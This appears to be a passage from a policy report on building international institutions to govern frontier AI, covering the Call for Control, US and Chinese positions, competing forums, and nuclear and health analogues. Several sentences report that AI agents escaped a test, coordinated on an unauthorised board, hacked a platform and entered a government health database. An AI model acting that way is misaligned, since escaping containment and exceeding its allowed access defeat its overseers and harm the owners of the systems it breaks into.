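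| Middle East and Central Asia | Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain), Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan), Hakan Fidan (Türkiye), Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates) |
| Africa | William Ruto (Kenya), Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa) |
| Asia-Pacific | Anthony Albanese (Australia), Lawrence Wong (Singapore) |
| North America | Mark Carney (Canada) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None |

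Published counts of signatories vary. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries plus the Commission. The higher figure may count Finland twice, because both its president and its prime minister signed. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The statement remained open to leaders of other countries.

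### What happened after the Call

Two days after the launch, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the incidents behind the discussion. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

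The July breach exposes a gap in the Call. Mandatory testing before deployment would not have prevented the breach, because the agents escaped from a test. A standard would also have to cover how securely developers run their tests, and perhaps how they use models internally before release.

Several speakers at the Council wanted parts of what the Call's signatories had requested, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep those systems safe, which would put the burden of proof on developers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed evaluation and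 verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models. The American representative, however, warned against moving towards "global governance".

Norway pursued the subject with Britain, which had not signed the Call. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 12 November, includes plans to share methods for testing AI and to make international governance more compatible. It creates no legal obligations and does not mention the Call. But it may be useful, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

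The closest thing to a direct follow-up was the UN Special Summit on AI Safety, held in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The Finnish transport and communications ministry summarised the summit's main message as human-centred, well-governed AI with more evenly shared benefits, which is much vaguer than an institution with standards and verification.

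Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported on 24 November that António Guterres wanted governments to agree within a year on a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks, with international oversight to keep humanity in control. Such a framework could be much less than an agency. A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, but it would be enough to agree on a common form for reporting incidents, which both Bengio and the Call's signatories had requested.

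### Robinson and Üzümcü's argument from other global risks

Four days before the Call, Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü made a similar appeal in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They argued that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson is a former president of Ireland who has chaired The Elders. Üzümcü used to lead the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants and verifies the destruction of chemical weapons.

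Robinson had been pressing for this for some time. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, she said in a statement from The Elders that voluntary agreements between companies and a few countries were not enough, and she called for binding rules that the whole world had agreed on.

Nuclear safeguards depend on inspections. In global health, international law requires governments to tell the World Health Organization about outbreaks that could become international emergencies, but the organisation cannot punish those that fail to do so. AI may need elements of both systems. Inspectors could check large data centres, while fast reporting would matter more after an AI agent had escaped or a thief had copied a model.

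### How the designs compare

This debate has focused much more on thresholds than on voting rules, though voting rules determine who can use an agency's powers. For each proposed AI agency modelled on an existing organisation, the table gives that organisation's voting rule.

| | Jurisdictional certification | Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Conditional treaty | Call for Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
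| Membership | Countries that meet the standard | Grows out of a network of allied countries | States that join the treaty | UN member states |
| Voting | ICAO's Council adopts standards by two-thirds; FATF decides by consensus | The IAEA's Board can find a breach by simple majority | Network of safety institutes decides on pauses | Left open |
| Trigger | A country fails its review | A country lacks a certified system | A model crosses a compute threshold and audits find unacceptable risk | A model crosses a capability threshold |
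| Sanction | Import bans and chip controls | No imports of advanced chips | A pause in development | None; states meet |
| Cost to countries without frontier developers | Must pay for a regulator or risk losing trade | Must build a certified system to buy the best chips | Low if the threshold is high, but little influence without a safety institute | None so far, with a promise of access to expertise |

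The pause in the conditional treaty shows why voting rules matter. If a pause needed the consent of the developer's own government, the United States could block one for any American company, but without that power it would have little reason to join. A possible compromise is a short automatic pause that the network could extend only by a large majority. This would at least give auditors time to examine the model.

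Of these designs, certification and the chip agreement would require the most from countries that build no frontier models. A small state might have to hire specialists to supervise an industry it does not have, just to keep buying chips for its hospitals and universities. A certifier could reduce this burden by requiring much less of countries with no large training runs, perhaps only a register of large data centres and someone to contact after an incident.

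### Capture by large states or companies

Critics can reasonably worry that the most powerful participants would end up running the agency. The companies that build frontier models know the most about them, and some of their leaders are already asking for common standards. Their support doesn't make the standards bad, but a large developer may prefer tests that suit its own models, or paperwork that smaller ones can't afford.

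An essay from the National University of Singapore (NUS) describes AI governance as mainly a problem between the public and private sectors, since every government faces technology that private companies built with little oversight. It argues that companies should take part in the discussion without controlling it. In practice, companies could supply evidence and comment on draft standards, but only governments would vote. The agency would also need its own testing staff and enough computing power to reproduce a company's results.

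Large states are harder to restrain. The United States made its own decision about Mexico's aviation regulator, and it could do the same with another country's AI regulator even if an international agency existed. A common certifier would still give smaller countries some protection if it published its criteria and let them appeal. Belfield's chip agreement would protect them less, because the states that control the chips could refuse to sell to a certified country that had annoyed them. The agreement would need to give certified countries a firm right to buy chips, as well as setting out when exporters must not sell.

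### Slowness

An agency that took decades to build could arrive too late. A former evaluator of anti-money-laundering standards responds to this objection in Fortune (2026), arguing that those standards changed behaviour widely without decades of treaty ratification. The evaluator credits a broad coalition that made evasion costly and obligations that applied to both governments and private companies.

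The example is good evidence that states can start without a treaty, but weaker evidence that they can keep up with AI. FATF plans to take six years over its current round of country reviews, and a six-year-old certificate would be little evidence of a country's ability to supervise new models. An AI certifier would need to review the countries with the largest developers more often, and could visit the others less often.

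Waiting for the United States and China also causes delay. The NUS essay argues that both countries will be indispensable in the long run but that the agency should start without waiting for them. It names Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as possible founders. Of these, only Germany, Singapore and two Gulf states were on the Call's launch list, so this coalition does not yet exist.

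A coalition without the two largest AI producers could not inspect most frontier developers, but it could make testing a condition of selling AI to its members. An AI company would find it difficult to ignore a rule shared by twenty countries, particularly if they included Germany, Canada and Spain.

### A closed club

The last objection comes from countries that might be excluded. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions can make AI less safe if excluded countries have no supervised alternative. People turn to unofficial tools, become more dependent on foreign cloud companies, or switch to suppliers outside Western regulation. In each case, regulators may see less of how AI is being used.

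Judging by existing chip controls, a chip embargo is unlikely to cut an excluded country off from advanced AI completely. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under export restrictions, released a highly capable model in January 2025 that anyone could download. Neither case proves that the controls failed, since China might have had many more chips without them.

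Supporters of certification can reply that their club is open to any country that meets the standard, but that rule is fair only if poorer countries can afford to meet it. The Call's signatories recognised this problem when they asked for access to expertise and evaluation in all regions, but they did not offer money or computing power.

Gomes favours an institution with functions similar to the IAEA's, alongside safeguards built into chips. He also considers a more immediate option, in which countries get subsidised access to monitored cloud services. A state that had failed certification could keep using advanced chips for research and public services while it built a regulator, and the agency could still see if anyone started a large training run.

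## The United States, China and competing forums

Any stronger AI agency would depend heavily on the United States and China, which produce most notable AI models. Both governments think frontier AI is risky enough to discuss with each other. But the United States rejects any international authority over its companies, while China supports work on AI at the UN and is also founding its own organisation.

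### What depends on the host states

An international body can reach AI developers only through the governments that host them. No UN body, for example, could have imposed or overturned the export control order that the US government placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026. Anthropic had announced in April that a new model, Claude Mythos, had found unknown vulnerabilities in software, and had shared it only with selected organisations so that they could protect their systems. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. Three days later the government's order restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that by July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos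 5 to approved American users.

A body without the United States and China could still do useful work. Chinese developers publish almost all their models for anyone to download, so testers in Kenya or Brazil could examine them without China's permission. They could also buy access to American models on public sale. They could not examine anything developers keep private, including models still in testing. This limit matters because OpenAI's July breach began in a test.

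Member countries could also agree on one form for reporting incidents, or refuse to buy models that no independent evaluator had examined. President Emmanuel Macron of France went further at the General Assembly in September, proposing that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model so that they don't depend on the United States or China (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*). If this worked, the coalition would have its own frontier developer to inspect, though that developer would start far behind its American and Chinese competitors.

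### The American position

In a speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and refused to "stifle growth" of something he called bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the United States would watch the technology through its own Department of Justice. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reported that he also dismissed the warnings of AI safety advocates by comparing them to warnings about climate change. The speech was consistent with the American vote against the UN Panel in February.

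At home, the administration relies mainly on voluntary measures. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that the order expressly avoids mandatory licensing and does not directly mention testing. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had agreements with five developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It is unclear whether the new scheme will connect to the center's work.

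A week after the speech, Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence", as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the first deadlines: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

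Outside audits go beyond the June order. But the companies made their promises to the White House, so a country that only uses their models has no right to see the auditors' findings.

The United States cooperates with other governments on AI when it can choose the partners and the subject. The State Department coordinates Pax Silica, an initiative launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined in June, half of them from Latin America, and the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

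Trump's worry about stifling growth is a much weaker reason to oppose shared warnings about AI incidents than to oppose licences or a pause in development. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed such warnings to China two days before the speech.

### The Chinese position

China has supported a role for the UN since at least October 2023, when its Global AI Governance Initiative backed discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a China-drafted resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

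China probably has several motives for this support. Developing countries are a large majority in the Assembly, and many want access to the technology China offers. China also gives up little by favouring an international institution while the United States opposes one. Nobody has yet asked China to let inspectors into a data centre, which would test its position much better.

Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit later that year. According to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries signed the founding agreement at the next Shanghai conference, in July 2026. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships there with 28 nations, mainly from the global South. The two figures would match if China was the twenty-ninth signatory.

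Chinese officials present the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation. They said its headquarters would tentatively be in Shanghai and that work to establish the organisation was speeding up. After signing an agreement to create a treaty organisation, governments usually still have to ratify it, pay for staff and agree on voting rules. It is therefore too early to treat the new body as a working rival to the UN.

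It could still attract many countries. The organisers of the Global Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions before the event. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. An organisation that offers poorer countries computing power, models and training would give their governments what they asked for, even if it did little about the dangers of frontier AI.

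China is also active on testing. At a UN summit in Geneva in July, a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative for organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. This could help countries without a testing institute, though they would want to know how the academy handled tests of Chinese models.

### Talks between the two governments

The United States, under President Joe Biden, and China agreed in November 2023 to discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. The meeting went badly, and MacCarthy and Schonander explain that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. Later that year, however, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping each affirmed that humans should control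 any decision to use nuclear weapons.

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi revived the idea of a dialogue on AI between their governments. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that they had agreed to hold one, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

American experts disagreed about what to expect. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wanted agreements that would limit China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hoped for a way to manage crises, with red lines on subjects such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both proposals were too ambitious. They recommended regular meetings where technical specialists would compare how they test models and reduce risks, without requiring concessions from either side. They also wanted to keep chip export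 controls off the agenda.

US and Chinese officials held the first talks in September, during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. He left out chip controls, as Stanciuc noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). During Xi's state visit to the United States later that week, he and Trump agreed to create the communication channel, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also promised another round of talks by November.

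MacCarthy and Schonander had raised a similar idea in July, that each side might promise to contact the other about urgent developments between meetings. The channel is still mostly a promise, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said a week earlier that the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight. It is unclear whether officials held the separate November round.

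The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. The effect would depend, for example, on what counts as "major" and whether an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds counts as involved. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, but without details.

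The Shenzhen meeting supports MacCarthy and Schonander's advice on export controls. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, but the leaders still reached an understanding on military AI. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Other countries would receive warnings from a US-China channel only if one of the two governments chose to pass them on. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database this year, for example, and Australia would depend on the US or China to relay any warning shared through the channel. But the talks do cover military AI, which the General Assembly excluded from the work of the Panel and the Global Dialogue.

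### What the smaller forums do

Several other bodies do narrower work on AI, and none of them can bind a government or a company.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes (launched November 2024) | Government testing bodies from a range of countries, without China | Shares research and develops common ways to test advanced models |
| Global Partnership on AI (part of the OECD since 2024) | More than 40 countries, many of them rich | Compares policies, maintains AI principles and collects evidence |
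| AI for Good Global Commission (launched July 2026) | About 44 political leaders, UN agency heads and company executives | Promotes wider access to AI and the internet |

The network of institutes comes closest of the three to doing an inspectorate's work, because its members test models. If governments ever agree on a capability threshold, they will need something like the network's shared methods to decide when a model has crossed it. MacCarthy and Schonander regretted China's exclusion and suggested the US-China talks could eventually grow into a wider network of specialised officials. They wanted any such forum to stay out of regulation.

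The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, also runs a reporting system for the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary code for AI developers that the G7 agreed on in 2023. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Officials updated the system in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention the process in their summit texts a month later. Because the code is voluntary, it may fade fairly quickly if leaders lose interest.

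The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, launched the AI for Good Global Commission with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. Its members include Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Anthropic's Jack Clark. At its first meeting, on 8 July, the Commission prioritized the 2.2 billion people still offline. That is a worthwhile priority, but a commission that includes the heads of AI companies would be a poor place to decide how strictly to regulate those companies.

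### One central body or a regime complex?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether governments should create one main organisation for AI or rely on a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. Drawing on the history of trade, the environment and other fields, they argued that a central body has more political weight and saves governments the cost of following many forums. But they also found that it can be slow to create and hard to reform, and that it may have to choose between strict rules that few states accept and weak rules that most accept.

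They thought a well-designed central body could help, but a badly designed one could be worse than having many. They expected AI governance to remain fragmented for the time being and recommended monitoring whether the separate institutions coordinated themselves or fell short.

Small forums have reached agreements faster since then. The first Global Dialogue took place almost 22 months after the UN adopted the Global Digital Compact. China collected 29 signatures for its organisation a year after proposing it, and the United States and China agreed on an incident channel four months after agreeing to talk. However, the UN Panel has published a report and the Dialogue has met, whereas the channel has no announced staff, and it is easier to agree quickly when the parties postpone such details.

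Neither approach has produced international authority over frontier developers. The rules that had force across borders in 2026 came from single jurisdictions, such as the American export order on Anthropic's models and the EU's AI Act. A central body would add authority only if the states where developers are based accepted it, and Trump has ruled that out. For now, the United States would not join a body strict enough for the Call for Control's signatories, and might accept only one that does little more than compare testing methods.

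The summer calendar is a better argument for centralisation. In July 2026 the Global Dialogue, a UN forum on the information society and the ITU's AI summit overlapped in Geneva, and the Shanghai conference began a week later. Anthropic can manage a schedule like that, and had an executive at the G7 summit in June, a seat on the ITU's commission in July and its chief executive at the Security Council in September. A ministry with two AI specialists would have to skip most of these meetings and may never learn which one was important.

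Having many forums also makes it easier to forum shop, or take an issue to whichever body is likely to give the best result. Cihon, Maas and Kemp described how rich countries moved intellectual property out of UN bodies and into trade negotiations, despite protests from developing countries. They did not think forum shopping was always harmful, and Kazakhstan's use of AI forums is a harmless example. It has joined Pax Silica, has a place on the ITU's commission and signed the Call for Control, and nobody loses because these do different things. It would be more worrying if the United States and China settled between themselves how to assess advanced models, because the other 191 UN members would have no say.

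Companies can choose their forum too. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Security Council on 23 September, a day after Trump's speech. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, stressed that they were going to the UN to ask for the oversight their president had just rejected. A developer that expects safety rules has good reason to want its foreign competitors to face the same ones. But neither man could commit the American government, which can veto any binding decision of the Council.

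The past two years support the claim that a regime complex is more resilient than a single organisation. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI. During that time, the network of institutes started work and both main editions of the International AI Safety Report came out. A single organisation that needed both powers might have stopped work. But institutions can replace one another only if they do the same job, and none of them carries out inspections.

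Incident reporting will probably show whether these institutions can coordinate themselves. The G7 leaders discussed incident sharing in June, the Call's signatories and Yoshua Bengio asked for it in September, and the United States and China are working on their own channel. If everyone adopts the same definition of an incident, the regime complex will have done fairly well without a central body. Such a body will look much more attractive if a ministry has to report the same breach on four different forms.

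### Choosing the next Secretary-General

A few states can delay decisions at a central institution, as the UN's selection of its next secretary-general currently shows. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and the Security Council has not agreed on a successor. According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), a candidate needs at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States.

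The Council held its tenth informal poll on 30 November. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) names four of the eight candidates, and their leaked results are below.

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
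| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan, who runs the UN's trade and development agency, has enough support to win, but either of the two permanent members against her could veto her. Nusseibeh is one vote short, and one permanent member opposes her, down from three on 20 November. Grossi, who heads the IAEA and is sceptical about global control of AI, is well behind.

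Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, said that all 15 members wanted a decision this year but that the Council might have to make "contingency plans". The UN has not announced what would happen on 1 January if the Council had not decided. Some diplomats think a senior official could run the organisation as a caretaker while the Council looks for new candidates.

A gap after Guterres leaves office would do less damage to the UN's existing AI bodies than to his plan for a global framework on AI risks. The Panel's members and the co-chairs of the next Dialogue are already in post. But Guterres wanted governments to agree on the framework within a year, and he will not be in office to press them. A caretaker could keep the meetings running but would have little standing to argue with the United States about a framework its president has already rejected.

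## How regional bodies connect to global ones in other fields

Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean already work with several global organisations through regional ones. Argentina and Brazil have a joint agency that inspects nuclear plants alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) also serves as the World Health Organization's office for the Americas. Two regional groups review their members' controls on money laundering against standards written by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). These arrangements give the region very different amounts of influence over final decisions.

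### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In 1990 Argentina and Brazil could both enrich uranium, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Officials began designing common accounting rules and a system of mutual inspections. At first they planned to have the two national nuclear commissions inspect each other, without creating a new organisation, according to a participant's account in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*.

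In July 1991, Brazil and Argentina signed a treaty that created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), and both congresses had approved it by December. ABACC's job is to verify that all nuclear material in the two countries is used only for peaceful purposes.

ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian nuclear plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine inspectors, none full-time. They work in the nuclear industry at home, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions. It used 55 in 2024. This keeps the permanent staff small and gives ABACC inspectors who know how such plants run. Because they inspect the neighbouring country's plants, they may also be less likely to sympathise with the operators.

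ABACC's inspectors make much the same checks as the IAEA's. They then write a report with their own conclusions, which ABACC's permanent technical staff evaluate again. *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reports have to be very detailed because the inspectors go back to their ordinary jobs afterwards.

If the staff cannot resolve a discrepancy, it may count as an anomaly, which they report to ABACC's governing Commission. The Commission, which has two members from each country, informs the governments of any breach, and the country responsible must correct it.

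In 2024 ABACC carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and made 61 visits to check that plants still matched their declared designs. It found no evidence that Argentina or Brazil had broken its commitments. ABACC reports 119 inspections at 75 facilities for 2025.

Mutual inspection protects each country against cheating by the other. It protects everyone else much less, because the two governments could in theory agree to ignore each other's violations. Other countries therefore had good reason to want the IAEA involved.

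### Joint inspections with the IAEA

Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement in December 1991, and it took effect in March 1994. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, and the IAEA accepted the existing agreement as meeting their safeguards obligations. The two countries therefore built a regional system and connected it to the IAEA before they joined the global treaty.

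Under the agreement, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), ABACC collects the operators' accounts and sends the IAEA monthly reports on changes in the amount of nuclear material. It must also send the reports of all its inspections under the agreement. The Commission has two members from each country, so it could deadlock over a serious finding, but the IAEA would still have the inspectors' report.

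Under the agreement, if a government considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, IAEA staff can study the documents on the government's or ABACC's premises without taking copies away. AI developers would probably ask for a similar rule.

ABACC and the IAEA plan their inspections together and work jointly where they can. Their inspectors draw samples at the same time from the same randomly chosen items, so a difference in their results cannot come from sampling different material. They also share equipment. In 2024 ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries' plants. In December 2025 six inspectors from each agency trained together on procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, according to ABACC.

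The largest joint task of 2024 was the transfer of used fuel from the Angra 2 reactor in Brazil to dry storage. ABACC's inspectors had to be on site almost continuously from April to September. This is partly why inspections took 387 inspector-days in Brazil that year and 156 in Argentina, though Argentina has twice as many facilities.

Each agency has to reach its own conclusion. The IAEA must take ABACC's inspections into account when it decides how many of its own to make, but it must also take independent measurements. The IAEA's Board of Governors makes the final judgement, and it must give a country a reasonable chance to reassure it before reporting the country to the UN Security Council. The Board's finding cannot go to arbitration, but other disputes can go to five arbitrators, two chosen by the IAEA and two by ABACC and the governments.

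Each party pays its own costs. The IAEA, rather than Argentina or Brazil, also pays for any extra measurements or samples that its inspectors request.

A liaison committee with members from all four parties should meet at least once a year to review how well this works, but it held only its 24th meeting in November 2026, in Rio de Janeiro, more than 32 years after the agreement took effect.

### Does the IAEA use the regional findings?

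ABACC has not reduced the IAEA's work as much as its supporters hoped. Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, calculated that about 37% of the IAEA's safeguards spending in 2023 was on countries that already have a regional inspectorate, either ABACC or Euratom (for the European Union). He complained that the IAEA had never published the standards a regional system must meet to count as effective and had ignored proposals for using regional findings in its evaluations.

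Marzo has served as ABACC's Secretary, so he has an interest in a larger role for it. His figure also does not show how much of the spending was duplication, because the EU, Argentina and Brazil have many nuclear plants and would need many inspections anyway. But the complaint about missing standards is fair, because a regional body can hardly earn more trust if nobody has told it what it would have to prove.

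The region has also shared technical knowledge with the rest of the world. ABACC developed a new way to sample uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, and laboratories in five countries and at the IAEA validated it. In *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item in the agenda* (Tropepi and Danese, 2025), the Argentine and Brazilian ambassadors to the UN described the method as cheaper and less intrusive than traditional techniques.

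Their letter asked the General Assembly to make ABACC an official observer, a status Euratom has had since 2011. ABACC had done three decades of technical work, and the Assembly had praised it by consensus in 2021. But after a proposal to take no action, the Assembly's legal committee closed the matter on 21 November 2025 without granting the status, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*.

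### The dispute over the Additional Protocol

The longest-running dispute about ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency shared by Argentina and Brazil, is whether it can replace the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. According to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force by June 2025. Argentina's country record at the IAEA, updated in early 2026, lists the four-party agreement between Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA, but no Additional Protocol.

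The question became urgent when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology, rewrote its rules on enrichment and reprocessing equipment, which can also produce material for bombs. Some members wanted to sell this equipment only to countries with an Additional Protocol. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa objected. A draft described by the Carnegie Endowment (2010) would have let Argentina and Brazil, the two members of ABACC, buy the equipment without one.

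*The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, by Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, sets out Brazil's reasons for refusing the protocol. Brazil considered it unfair to place more intrusive demands on countries without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers neglected their promise to disarm. It also expected extra costs and a burden on its nuclear industry. It believed mutual inspections already provided more assurance than an ordinary safeguards agreement.

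Critics replied that ABACC and the protocol serve different purposes. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2011) that a regional arrangement "can in no way meet the objective" of the protocol.

In June 2011 the group's 46 members agreed, as a compromise, that a buyer must have an Additional Protocol or, "pending this", apply suitable safeguards with the IAEA. These can include a regional system approved by the IAEA's Board. According to a text hosted by the Cyber Policy Portal, the suppliers in doing so recognised the four-party agreement as politically equivalent. Jonas and colleagues argue instead that the suppliers trusted the two countries' record and used "pending this" to express a hope that both will eventually sign protocols. Goorevich chaired one of the group's committees, so he knew the negotiations well but had a reason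 to defend the result.

The critics are right about the limits on what inspectors can find. ABACC and the IAEA both spend most of their time at declared facilities, and the four-party agreement lets the IAEA look elsewhere only through a special inspection, an exceptional step. The IAEA therefore concludes each year that the two countries' *declared* material remained in peaceful use, but it cannot conclude this about all their material. Having a second team inspect the declared plants does not extend the conclusion to undeclared material.

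The compromise also removed one practical reason for Argentina and Brazil to sign a protocol, because they could buy sensitive equipment without one.

Brazil's plan to build a nuclear-powered submarine will be a harder test for the system. The four-party agreement allows a country to use nuclear material for naval propulsion under special procedures instead of the usual ones. Brazil would have to inform the IAEA through ABACC and agree on an arrangement that does not expose classified information about the vessel. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions to nuclear development* that ABACC's importance "will only grow" as this work proceeds.

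### PAHO and the WHO share an office

In health, the regional body is older than the global one by almost half a century. Governments in the Americas founded a sanitary bureau in Washington in 1902, mainly to stop ships from spreading diseases such as yellow fever while closing ports for no longer than necessary. They gave it a stronger legal basis in the Pan American Sanitary Code of 1924 and a constitution in 1947.

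The World Health Organization (WHO) began work in 1948, and under its constitution older regional bodies were to become part of it "in due course". The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) instead kept its own constitution, members and money. Under a 1949 agreement, its governing council also serves as the WHO's regional committee for the Americas, and its staff in Washington serve as the regional office. PAHO can run its own programmes as long as they are compatible with WHO policy and have separate funding.

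The same person leads the work of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) in the Americas. PAHO's members elect their director, whom the WHO's Executive Board then appoints as its regional director. Although the Board has a formal say, in practice PAHO's members choose who fills both posts.

PAHO's member governments fund it directly and also through the WHO, which sends part of its budget back to the Americas. PAHO's staff plan how to spend the money from both sources, along with donations, in a single programme. Governments in the region therefore pay twice, but in return they help control the money they give PAHO directly, which the WHO cannot reassign to another continent.

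A regional organisation can be independent of its global partner and still depend heavily on one member. The United States owes by far the largest contribution to PAHO, and in 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, unpaid dues, most of them American, brought PAHO close to insolvency.

PAHO's separate constitution was also useful when the United States and Argentina announced in early 2025 that they would leave the WHO. Both remained members of PAHO, so their health officials could go on working with the same staff in Washington, though on a different legal basis.

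### Buying vaccines together

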